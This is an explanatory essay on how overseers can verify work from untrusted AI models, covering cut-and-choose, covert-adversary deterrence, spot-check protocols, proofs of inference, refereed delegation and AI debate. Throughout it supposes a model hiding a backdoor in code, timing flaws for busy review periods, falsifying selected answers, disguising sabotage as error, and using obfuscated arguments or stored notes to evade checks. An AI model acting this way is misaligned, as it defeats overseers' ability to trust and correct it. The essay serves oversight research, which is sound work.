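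Cryptographers have found one way to use batching inside a single large task. Evans and colleagues describe a family of protocols called LEGO, in which the proposer makes a large stock of identical NAND gates instead of whole circuits. The chooser tests some of the gates and puts the rest into small buckets. Each bucket works as one reliable gate as long as most of the gates in it are good. Because NAND gates are enough to build any circuit, the parties can connect the buckets into whatever circuit they need. Software has no comparable standard part. A payment module and a login module are both made of simple instructions, but most of what could go wrong is in how the programmer combined them.

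### Hiding how many items will be opened

Before 2016, cut-and-choose protocols generally announced in advance how many circuits the chooser would open. Zhu and colleagues noticed that this helps a cheating proposer. In a majority scheme, a proposer who knows the chooser will run 21 circuits makes exactly 11 bad ones, because more would only increase the risk of getting caught.

They therefore treat the exchange as a game in which the proposer decides how many bad circuits to make and the chooser decides how many to open. The total number of circuits is public. The chooser draws the number to open from a probability distribution and keeps it secret until the proposer has committed to every circuit. A computer can quickly find the distribution that uses the fewest resources while keeping every possible cheat's chance of success below the target, because this is a linear programming problem.

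The solution also depends on how many times more resources it takes to run a circuit than to check one. The proposer has to send the whole circuit if the chooser will run it. If the chooser will only check it, the proposer can send a short fingerprint and later the random seed to rebuild it from. If running takes ten times as many resources as checking, the proposer makes 361 circuits in the best majority scheme. The chooser runs 23 of them with probability 72%, 21 with probability 21%, and fewer the rest of the time. If running takes 100 times as many, the proposer makes 514 circuits and the chooser nearly always runs 13.

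| | Bandwidth saved when running costs 10 times as much as checking | Bandwidth saved when running costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 13.5% | 65.3% |
| One good circuit is enough | 26.4% | 57.0% |

Most of the saving at the higher ratio comes from opening far more circuits, because opening them takes few resources. In the majority scheme, randomising the number opened adds only about 1% to 11% at cost ratios up to 100, and Zhu and colleagues found that randomisation makes very little difference to batched schemes. *Cost-Aware Cut-and-Choose Games with Applications in Cryptography and Prefix-Free Codes* (Zhu and Huang, 2017) later gave an efficient way to find the best strategy in a related game where the number of challenges is hidden.

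Neither source of savings carries over well to the code review. The difference in effort is reversed, since using an unread part takes none and reading one may take an hour. The model also doesn't have to match the number of bad parts to the number left unread, as a proposer does when it needs a majority. If there is one bad part, the chance of catching it depends only on the average number of parts read, but if there are several, varying that number makes the reviewer more likely to miss them all. A reviewer who always reads ten parts misses all ten bad ones 33% of the time, while one who reads either none or twenty, with equal probability, misses them all 55% of the time.

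Keeping the reviewer's workload secret is still useful if it varies anyway, because a model that knew the busy weeks could save its flaws for them.

### A fair chance of getting caught

A reviewer who can check only ten parts will never reduce the chance of a successful cheat to one in a trillion. A sample that small may still be useful against a proposer who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught. Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, call such a party a covert adversary. They think many companies and politicians fit this description because getting caught would be too embarrassing.

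A protocol's *deterrence factor*, $\varepsilon$, is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. A modest factor requires few circuits. If the chooser opens all but one of the proposer's circuits, $\varepsilon$ is 1/2 with two circuits and 9/10 with ten. Lindell's later protocol reaches 0.99 with eight circuits, while the older majority method needed 24.

The factor applies to each attempt, so a proposer that rarely cheats will rarely get caught. If it cheats in one run out of 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 1/2, the chooser is only guaranteed to catch it in about one run out of 200. The factor also has to hold for the hardest attempt to detect. For the code change, that is a single bad part, so $\varepsilon$ is only 0.10. It would be 0.67 if the reviewer somehow knew that the model had nothing to gain from fewer than ten bad parts.

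Aumann and Lindell's definition covers every kind of adversary, including those that don't mind getting caught, but it guarantees detection, and a cheat who gets caught may already have done damage. They therefore offer weaker and stronger versions of the definition. In the strongest, a cheat who gets caught learns nothing about the other party's data. Reviewing code before release is closest to the strongest version, because a flaw the reviewer finds never runs. An audit of what a model did last month is closer to the weaker versions.

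Their definition also rules out false accusations, since otherwise a party that cheated could blame a technical fault. They even allow a protocol to treat a party that stops halfway as a cheat, reasoning that an honest party can save its work to disk and resume after a crash. Code review can't meet this standard, because a flaw in code may be an honest mistake, and a model that planted one deliberately can always say it was a mistake.

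Detecting cheating may not deter it much if nobody else believes the accusation. Asharov and Orlandi (2012), in *Calling out Cheaters*, give the example of a citizen who catches a powerful company cheating but can't prove it, because the citizen could have forged the record of the exchange. In their protocol, the honest party also obtains a certificate that anyone can check. Nobody can forge one against an innocent party, and publishing it doesn't reveal the honest party's data. They argue that public exposure is so much worse than private detection that a smaller deterrence factor is enough. In Khambhati, Tiwari and colleagues' *Mosaic* (2026), a protocol for Bitcoin, proof of fraud lets the other party claim the cheat's deposit.

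A company or a Bitcoin user clearly has something to lose. It is harder to determine whether a model would regard anything as a penalty, and how large a penalty must be to deter it.

### Commitment, an unpredictable draw and a clear verdict

Random checks only constrain a proposer who has committed to the items, and the commitment has to cover everything that affects how an item behaves. Aumann and Lindell describe an attack on protocols that leave out the keys. A scrambled circuit works only with the right keys, and a dishonest proposer could, at least in theory, build one that computes the agreed function with one set of keys and something else with another. It would then hand over the good keys for the circuits that the chooser opens and the bad keys for those the chooser runs. Aumann and Lindell prevent this by making the proposer commit to its keys when it sends the circuits. Code can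 have the same weakness. If part of a program takes instructions from a file or a website that the model can change after the review, a reviewer learns little about what that part will do by reading it. AI auditors have the same concern, and in *ReplayAudit* (2026) a company that trains a model for a customer seals a record of every training step before anyone draws the steps to check.

A proposer might also refuse to open an item once it sees which one the chooser picked. Asharov and Orlandi consider a prover who has a good answer to only one of two possible challenges. If it gets the other challenge, it stops responding, which is suspicious but doesn't prove that it cheated. They solve this by making the prover hand over signed answers to both challenges in a form that lets the chooser read only one, without the prover learning which. An overseer can solve the problem more simply by collecting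 all 100 parts before drawing any.

The draw also has to be unpredictable to the proposer. Reviewers who choose "at random" by instinct probably have habits, and a model that has seen many of their reviews may predict their choices. Real random numbers avoid this, provided the model can't influence or read the machine that generates them.

An overseer can sample at random and still follow its suspicions. Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure for people questioning a model's claims. In each round, with a chosen probability, the person checks a requirement drawn at random from a complete list. The guarantee comes entirely from these random checks, so the person can use the other questions to pursue anything that looks odd. The code reviewer, for example, might draw seven parts at random and choose three by suspicion, applying the formula only to the seven.

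Finally, the chooser has to be able to tell whether an opened item is good. With a scrambled circuit, the chooser can check this mechanically by rebuilding the circuit from its seed and comparing the two. Some cryptographic checks are less reliable. In early versions of LEGO, testing a bad gate exposed it only a quarter of the time, and Zhu and colleagues include such a detection rate in their calculations. If a reviewer recognises only half of the bad parts they read, the chance of missing all ten bad parts rises from 33% to 59%.

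A chooser who makes random mistakes can compensate by checking more, but may need hundreds of checks. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule that must satisfy 100 requirements and a person who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. If the person checks one randomly drawn requirement in each round, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%.

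More checking doesn't help if the chooser makes the same mistake every time. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) tested a method that compares an AI system's recorded answer with fresh samples and accepts it if they are similar enough. When the recorded answer was a confident but false answer to the right question, the method accepted it in 26 of 29 trials with one sample and in 27 of 29 with five. Extra samples measured the similarity more precisely, but the false answers really were similar enough to pass. Likewise, a reviewer who can't recognise a certain kind of backdoor will miss it even if they read all 100 parts.

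## The view that one model can be verified by spot checks alone

A reviewer who reads ten random parts out of 100 will probably miss a single bad one. This matters less if no single part can change the overall result. Chen and colleagues study computations like this, whose conclusion stays the same even if a small share of the answers behind it are wrong. To pass off a false conclusion, a model would have to give many wrong answers, and a modest random sample would probably contain one of them. The overseer could then check a single untrusted model by asking a human expert a few questions, without needing a second model as an opponent. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage because they doubt that the second model can be relied on.

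### Proofs that have to consult a person

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs with a single untrusted prover can verify the answer to any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long. In these proofs, the two parties translate every step of the computation into equations, and the verifier tests them at random points, where a false claim almost always fails.

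This requires the verifier to know exactly how each step works. If one step is to ask a lawyer whether a clause is enforceable, nobody can write that step as an equation. Chen and colleagues treat such a step as a call to an *oracle*, which answers a question without showing how it reached the answer. A human judgement oracle stands for a person who answers one question at a time, so the number of calls to it measures how much human attention a protocol needs. An oracle can also represent a large database, such as the web.

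A result "relativizes" if it still holds when the computation can consult any oracle. Shamir's theorem does not relativize. In a 2025 post that Chen and colleagues quote, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Guan and colleagues explain that nobody knows what abilities future AI will have, so a guarantee shouldn't depend on understanding how every step works internally.

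No protocol can meet this standard for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, consider an oracle that gives a random answer to each new question. They prove that some computations of $t$ steps can't be verified with a number of queries that grows more slowly than $t$. The verifier therefore saves little over doing the computation itself, even if it can question the prover over many rounds and only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power.

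Suppose, for example, that a model asks the oracle 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. Changing one randomly chosen answer would reverse the correct report, but a verifier that asks 100 of the questions has only a 1% chance of asking that one. A cheating prover can use the old answer and behave exactly as an honest prover would have before the change. In 99% of cases the verifier sees no difference, so if it accepts honest work, it will nearly always accept the false report too. When the outcome depends on every answer, the verifier therefore has to check essentially all of them.

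Some useful protocols are still possible. Many conclusions don't depend on every answer, and a real oracle's answers, unlike random ones, may follow a pattern. Chen and colleagues have a protocol for each case.

### Fixing the answers before the check

A computation is *ε-robust* if its result stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers are wrong. Early answers may determine later questions, so an answer is wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked. A mistake that changes the later questions therefore counts as one wrong answer, and a robust computation must still reach the same result.

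Suppose the model's questions come in rounds, with later rounds depending on earlier answers. The main protocol then works as follows.

1. The model does the whole job and records every question and answer. It sends the overseer a checksum of each round's record, which is a summary that would come out differently for any two records that are both close to the true one.
2. The model proves that its conclusion follows from something close to the true record and consistent with the checksums. The proof is of a kind that lets the overseer read only a few entries, at positions the model couldn't predict.
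3. The model reveals the questions and answers at those positions. The overseer puts the same questions to a person and rejects the work if any answer differs.
4. The model may have answered truthfully but asked the wrong questions. Working back from the last round, it proves that the questions it revealed follow from earlier answers, and the overseer checks a few of those answers with a person too. The questions in the first round depend only on the task, so a classical interactive proof is enough for them.

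Without the checksums, the model could wait until the overseer requested entries and then pick, from the many records close to the true one, whichever fitted best. The checksums prevent this by fixing one record in advance. They are a weaker commitment than sealed envelopes, because two records that are far from the truth may share a checksum, but they don't rely on cryptography, so the protocol works even against a model with unlimited computing power.

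The number of questions for the person grows roughly as $\sigma d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of rounds and $2^{-\sigma}$ is the chance that a false result passes. Apart from logarithmic factors, this number doesn't depend on how many answers the model relied on in total. But the overseer's computer has to do more work as the record gets longer.

Chen and colleagues also give a simpler version for models that can't break standard cryptography. The model seals its whole record with a cryptographic fingerprint that lets it reveal single entries later. It gives a short proof that the sealed record leads to its conclusion, and the overseer opens $2/\varepsilon$ entries at random. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, the chance that the sample misses all of them is at most

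$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le \frac{1}{e^{2}}\approx 0.135.$$

### A contract with 20,000 judgements

Suppose a model drafts a long contract and claims that the contract deserves a good grade. The grade depends on 20,000 small judgements that a lawyer could make, such as whether a definition is clear. It is 1% robust, so it can be false only if more than 200 of the model's answers are wrong. The overseer picks $2/0.01 = 200$ answers at random and asks a lawyer the same questions. If the grade is false, the chance of finding no wrong answers is at most $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. This limit falls to 1.8% with 400 questions and to one in a million with 1,375.

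A 13% failure rate may be acceptable for a training signal, but not for a contract the company is about to sign. The lawyer's workload depends heavily on how robust the grade is.

| Robustness $\varepsilon$ | Wrong answers needed for a false grade | Answers to check ($2/\varepsilon$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 2,000 | 20 |
| 1% | More than 200 | 200 |
| 0.1% | More than 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | More than 2 | 20,000 |

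In the last row, the overseer has to check as many answers as the model gave, as expected from the theorem of Barbara and colleagues.

These figures assume that the lawyer always gives the same answer to the same question. If the lawyer disagrees with an honest model 2% of the time, an honest contract will pass all 200 checks less than 2% of the time. The overseer would have to tolerate some disagreement, and then determine whether the rate is 2%, as it would be for an honest model, or about 3%, as it would be if 1% of the model's answers were false. Doing this with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes roughly 2,800 checks.

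The protocol also treats the lawyer's answers as correct by definition. It can show that the grade is the one this lawyer would have reached by answering all 20,000 questions, including any mistakes the lawyer would have made.

### Rewinding the model

A company that runs an AI model on its own machines can save the model's exact state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to avoid both checksums and cryptography. After the model works out all its answers, the overseer saves a snapshot and asks for one answer, then restores the snapshot before asking for each of the others. The model has no memory of the earlier questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them.

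For a robust computation, the overseer needs to ask the oracle on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions, regardless of the number of rounds. After a one-time preparation, the overseer's computing time does not depend on the size of the whole computation. Avoiding cryptography may also be prudent when the prover is a capable AI. Guan and colleagues point out that AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptography. They cite AI-discovered results that, if correct, would refute a well-known conjecture about how hard certain problems are and allow a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Those results were still under review when the paper was written.

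Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on 50 images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier standing in for the human judge. The classifier guesses a digit from six pixels of an image. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and reports whether a majority of the guesses favour a particular digit. Each computation involved up to 67 million questions to the classifier. The verifier needed a median of only 74 to 80 questions to limit the chance of accepting a false result to $2^{-40}$. For the largest computations, this was 840,000 times fewer than the computation itself required.

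This shows that the protocol works in practice, but the task was easy. So few checks can give that much security only if about 30% of the answers would have to be wrong to produce a false result. If only 1% had to be wrong, the same security would take about 2,760 checks. At the largest sizes, the prover also took about 60 times as long to produce the proof as the computation itself took.

Rewinding fails if the model can store information somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore. A model that can write to a file or a website could save a note about each question, and many AI agents need this kind of access for their tasks. The overseer would have to run the check in a sealed environment.

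### Which conclusions survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that changes whenever someone gets one answer wrong wouldn't mean much. This is a good argument for some tasks. An overall grade for a contract's clarity, for example, shouldn't depend on any one sentence.

The argument for spot checks is much less convincing for safety. The claim that none of the 100 parts of a code change contains a backdoor is false if even one of them does. A model could tell the truth about 99 parts and lie about one, so the reviewer would have to check all 100 to be sure of finding the backdoor. Similarly, a single clause in a contract may transfer all the company's patents to somebody else. Random sampling is therefore weak against a single act of sabotage, and the approach of Chen and colleagues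 can't remove that weakness.

Even a conclusion based on a vote may not be robust. Suppose a contract passes if at least half of the judgements are favourable. If the true share is 40%, a model has to falsify 10% of the answers to get the contract through, and 20 checks would probably expose this. If the true share is 49.9%, it only has to falsify 0.1%, which 20 checks would probably miss. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every possible input, which a simple majority vote can't satisfy because some inputs could produce a near tie. Guan and colleagues only require it for the input at hand, but the overseer doesn't know how close the vote really was.

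The overseer can avoid this problem by rejecting contracts that would pass only narrowly. If it requires the model to claim at least 60% favourable answers, a contract whose true share is below 50% can pass only if more than 10% of the answers are false. However, the overseer then also rejects good contracts whose true share is between 50% and 60%.

Chen and colleagues suggest making other tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with occasional human slips, but not necessarily against a model that chooses which answers to falsify. If five people judge each of the 100 parts of the code change, the model can hide a bad part by falsifying three of the 500 answers, or 0.6%, compared with 1% when one person judges each part. By the $2/\varepsilon$ rule, the overseer would then have to check about 333 answers,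 even though one person could have judged all 100 parts. Redundancy also doesn't help if everyone has the same blind spot.

A better kind of redundancy would make one flaw affect many answers. The overseer could ask the model whether a random half of the parts contains a backdoor, and repeat this with many different halves. If one part were bad, a model that always said no would be wrong about half the time, and ten checks would miss this less than once in a thousand. However, a person would have to read 50 of the 100 parts to check each answer, so ten checks would take 500 readings, five times as many as reading the whole change once. This kind of redundancy would save work only if people could judge large pieces almost as quickly as small ones.

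Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust and whether redundancy can be turned into a general theory. They also note a more basic limit. Their overseer knows the procedure for getting from the individual answers to the conclusion and lacks only the resources to carry it out, but nobody can write down such a procedure for many of the tasks people would like to give a very capable model.

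Their other protocol doesn't need robustness, but the oracle has to be a *low-degree polynomial*, meaning a fairly simple algebraic formula gives all its answers. Two different such formulas agree at very few points. If the model commits to false answers, they will therefore differ from the true ones almost everywhere, so one query at a random point is enough to expose them. A database can be converted into this form, but the overseer then needs a way to evaluate the formula at points that don't correspond to any entry. There is no obvious way to put such a question to a person. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn to imitate.

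### Checking which model ran

Spot checks can also help answer the narrower question of whether a company used the AI model it says it used. A customer who pays for a large model can't easily tell if the company has substituted a cheaper one. The company could prove that it carried out every step correctly, but such proofs take too long to be practical. With zkLLM, a leading system of this kind, proving one run of the language model Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds.

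Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose checking a small random part of the run instead. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron $j$ computes its value, or activation, from those of the neurons that feed into it:

$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big),$$

where the weights $w_{ij}$ are the numbers the model learned in training and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Someone the client trusts first publishes a commitment to the correct weights. For each query, the server commits to the *trace*, the list of all activations, and sends the output. The client then draws a random path from an output neuron back to the input, with one neuron in each layer. The server opens the activations and weights that feed into each neuron on the path, and the client recomputes that neuron's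 value. If any value is wrong, it rejects the answer.

Anchuri and colleagues found that differences between models usually show up only in later layers. Checking neurons at random places would be simpler than checking a complete path, but a check in an early layer would often pass even though the final output was wrong. A complete path always includes the later layers, and it ends at the input, which the client knows and the server can't change.

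The method depends on different models leaving different traces, even when they are closely related. Anchuri and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They used 3,522 pictures of dogs, which both models had learned to recognise, and drew 50 random paths for each picture. On each of the 176,100 paths, the average gap between the two models' activations was at least 0.07, where zero is a perfect match. They also compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version it was made from. The average gap grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

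A dishonest server might try to forge a trace that fits the correct model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B with gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers step by step to reduce the mismatch. In about 3.5 million path checks, the average gap never fell below 0.37. In another attack, they swapped the most and least likely next words in the true model's output and tried to construct matching activations, but this also left detectable gaps every time.

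The savings over a full proof are large, except in the size of the proof.

| For one run of Llama-2-7B | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Server's time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388.3 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |
| Client's time to verify | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |

The failed forgeries are evidence that a few particular attacks don't work, but a better one may exist. Anchuri and colleagues point out that if the server alters a single neuron in a layer of $N$, a random path passes through it with probability $1/N$. The layers of Llama-2-7B have at least 4,096 neurons, so the client would need around 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching the change. Protecting language models against servers that can alter the trace arbitrarily is still an open problem.

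A low chance of detection may be enough against a company that routinely substitutes a cheaper model, because it would have to avoid being caught over millions of queries and would face penalties if it were. The check could also help people who oversee AI, since they can learn little from safety tests if the service secretly runs a different model from the one tested. A provider could show auditors an unbiased model while giving its users a biased one.

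However, this check guards against a dishonest server and assumes that whatever the correct model computes is the right answer. A model that deliberately hides a flaw in the code it writes is still running its published weights exactly, so its trace would pass the check on every path.

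## The view that a rival model should choose what to challenge

If only one of the 100 parts of a code change contains a backdoor, random checks will probably miss it. The overseer doesn't know where the backdoor is, but a second model similar in ability to the untrusted one might find it. The overseer could reward this rival for every flaw it exposes, let it choose which part to challenge, and judge only that part.

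The overseer doesn't have to trust the rival, because if the rival challenges a sound part, the overseer reads it, finds nothing wrong and rules against the rival. However, the rival has to be able to find the flaw, and a dishonest proposer can sometimes make this impossible.

### Halving a disagreement

Computer scientists used this idea for ordinary computations before anyone applied it to language models. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client who can't run a long computation and hires several servers to run it instead. If two servers return different answers, a referee, who can be the client, finds out which one is wrong by checking a single step. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes the procedure, known as refereed delegation, roughly as follows.

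1. Each server runs the program on a deterministic machine, whose next state depends only on its current state. It commits to the final state by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of the machine's whole memory.
2. The servers agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The referee asks both for the fingerprint of the state halfway through.
3. If the halfway fingerprints match, the servers diverged in the second half. If not, they diverged in the first half. The referee repeats the question within that half.
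4. Eventually one step remains, and the servers agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. The referee carries out this step and rejects the server that got it wrong.

Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a computation of $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ steps takes 20 rounds, and one twice as long takes 21. Even to check the one step left in dispute, the referee doesn't need the machine's whole memory, because a server can use the fingerprint to prove what was in the few memory cells that step uses.

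The client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers. Several blockchain projects now settle disputes this way. Anyone can join such a network, so a cheat could register a thousand fake servers and force an honest one to refute them all. Nehab and Teixeira arrange the disputes as a tournament, in which the honest server's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of opponents, so a thousand opponents would take about ten rounds.

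*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. A company that pays someone else to train a model can't easily tell whether the trainer stopped early or planted a backdoor, but it could hire two trainers to do the same job. If their results differ, the referee finds the first training step where they diverged, then the first operation in that step where they diverged. It recomputes only this operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The trainers save a limited number of checkpoints and rerun the disputed stretch when necessary. With 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, they rerun less than 6% of the training.

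The main obstacle is that two honest trainers with different chips may get slightly different numbers, which the referee would mistake for cheating. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$, and different chips add in different orders. Arun and colleagues therefore fix the order of the arithmetic. This adds about 60% to the running time of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on one powerful chip, but training the same model on a smaller chip takes almost five times as long. *TAO* (2025) instead permits differences within a tolerance set for each operation. Even with two trainers and reproducible arithmetic, the protocol can take less than ten times as much computation as running the program once. A cryptographic proof of the same work takes at least 10,000 times as much.

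If both trainers lie, the referee will accept one of the false results. A correct ruling shows only that a trainer followed the agreed program, not that code written by the resulting model is safe.

### One path through an argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) extends the approach to claims that only a person can judge. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

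Their clearest example is counting primes. Suppose the proposer says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It has to split its count, so it says there are five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The rival attacks the count up to 10, which the proposer then splits into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The rival attacks the second of these, and the judge checks the five numbers and finds that only 7 is prime. If the total is false and the parts add up to it, at least one part must be false, so an honest rival always has something to attack. A count up to a trillion would take about 40 splits, but the judge would still only do simple sums and test one number at the end.

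In the code review, the proposer might claim that no part of the change sends customer data outside the company. It supports this with a subclaim about each group of ten parts, and the rival picks one group and then one part within it. The proposer then argues that this part sends data only to an address in a settings file, and that only administrators can edit the file. The rival challenges the second statement, and the reviewer looks up who can edit the file. Even a reviewer who couldn't judge the program's security can answer this question. A rival can therefore help a reviewer who lacks skill as well as one who lacks time, which random sampling can't do.

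The procedure is quick because it follows only one path through the argument. The rival has to pick one point to challenge and stick to it, and the proposer loses the debate if that point fails, even if its other points are good. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and one game between two strong players is good evidence of which is better.

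"AI Safety via Debate" proves that debate can settle the same wide class of problems as Shamir's interactive proofs, with a judge that does only modest computing. However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. For example, to challenge the half with the error in a count of the primes up to a trillion, the rival has to know how many primes each half really contains.

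### Physics experts and lay judges

*Writeup* describes tests of debate that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people in place of the models. People who understood the physics questions debated them before judges who did not. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

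Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of its argument. The researchers therefore split the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims.

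The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording. In a question about a melting iceberg, "the iceberg's displacement" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it. Each meaning made a different half of a false argument true, so a debater who hadn't settled on a meaning could defend whichever half the opponent attacked.

Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy can't adapt its answer because it doesn't know which claim is now under attack, so the answer acts as a commitment. Cross-examination is easy to do with a model, but the researchers had to approximate it with people, for example by bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

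Cross-examination seemed to help, but the researchers then ran into a problem they couldn't solve. Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater knows the argument must be wrong somewhere, because its conclusion is false, but doesn't know what to attack. They call this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, it was possible to construct one for every physics question they were studying.

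### A flaw that neither side can find

Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose $N$ is the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long. A computer can quickly show that $N$ is composite, but finding its factors is extremely hard.

Suppose $N$ is the product of two primes, and a dishonest proposer claims that $N$ is prime. The proposer divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{N}$ into ten intervals and makes ten subclaims, each saying that one of the intervals contains no factor of $N$. Exactly one subclaim is false, because the smaller of the two primes must be in one of the intervals. The rival can tell that one is false, but can't identify it without making progress towards factoring $N$. The proposer has not identified it either, and doesn't need to in order to make the subclaims.

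If the intervals are all equally likely to contain the factor, a rival who picks blindly is right one time in ten. The proposer then divides the chosen interval into ten smaller ones, and the rival has to guess again. Its chance of still being on the trail of the factor after three levels is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^3=\tfrac{1}{1000}.$$

Once the rival picks an interval that doesn't contain a factor, everything the proposer says about that interval is true and the rival can't win. A rival that knew the factor would always pick correctly, so the same procedure can catch the lie every time or almost never, depending on what the rival knows. Partial knowledge may not be enough. A rival that picks correctly 90% of the time reaches the flaw in 73% of debates with three levels but only 12% of those with 20.

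The code review has the same difficulty. A rival that has seen similar programs may be confident that the change has a security hole but not know where. If it has to name one of the 100 parts, it will be right 1% of the time, whereas a reviewer who ignored it and read ten parts at random would include the right part 10% of the time.

The overseer could instead rule for the rival whenever the rival expresses confidence that a flaw exists. But then a dishonest rival could defeat every long, correct argument by expressing the same confidence. Suppose an honest proposer shows that $N$ is composite by running a standard test and proving, in many steps, that the test works. A dishonest rival can reply that one of the steps is wrong but that it doesn't know which. To the overseer, this debate looks the same as one between a dishonest proposer and an honest rival, because in both, one side defends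 a long argument and the other disputes it. Inspecting a step would rarely distinguish the two debates, since almost every step of the dishonest argument is also sound.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring argument itself would defeat debate. An honest debater could probably explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves very little, whereas a mistake in the proof of a standard test would be easier to spot. They found the false physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones, which were also long and could also fail because of a single error. In one pair of honest arguments, they had written about 30 steps for each and covered less than half of the argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest side on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

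They also give a general recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim $F$, the proposer finds a statement $A$ that is equally likely to be true or false as far as anyone can tell, then claims both that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if $A$ is false, but nobody knows which. The proposer defends each claim in the same way, using another uncertain statement. The number of claims doubles at each level, but only one at the bottom is false, so after ten levels there is one false claim among 1,024.

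Halving works in refereed delegation because an honest server has run the whole program. It has the correct state at every midpoint, so it can immediately detect a false one reported by the other server. The program also fixes the steps in advance, so a cheating server can't replace them with steps that are harder to check. In a debate, by contrast, the proposer decides how to split the argument, so it can choose subclaims that the rival has never evaluated and can't settle, even when the rival is just as capable and has correctly identified the conclusion as false.

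Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must either be small or be so robust that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are wrong. Chen and colleagues place a similar condition on spot checks by a single model, and they believe that many important decisions don't meet it.

Their evidence is fairly thin. It comes from a small team working on physics puzzles, and according to a reply under their post, they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the planted errors. Still, mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so flaws that experts can't find occur even when nobody is trying to hide them.

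### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by removing the recursion. In the simplest version of its protocol, the proposer writes out its whole computation, including its prediction of how a person would answer each question of judgement. The rival names one step it considers wrong. The overseer checks that step, asking a person at most one question, and rules for the proposer if the step is right and for the rival if it is wrong.

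Every step is small enough for a person to judge, and the protocol assumes that the rival can predict those judgements. The rival can therefore check each step and find the false one. If the original task takes $T$ steps, an honest debater needs time of order $T\log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$.

Letting a rival choose what to challenge overcomes a limit on what a single model can prove. Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. Without a rival, an overseer has to check essentially all the answers. A rival can compare them with its own predictions and identify a false one, so the overseer asks a person only that question. For the same reason, the reviewer would have to read only one part to expose a single backdoor, provided the rival can recognise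 it.

However, this version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version in which the proposer states the probability that a person would say yes. In their example, the proposer reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study because it predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the rival objects, the overseer asks many people whether they see a flaw, and rules for the proposer if the share who do is close enough to three quarters.

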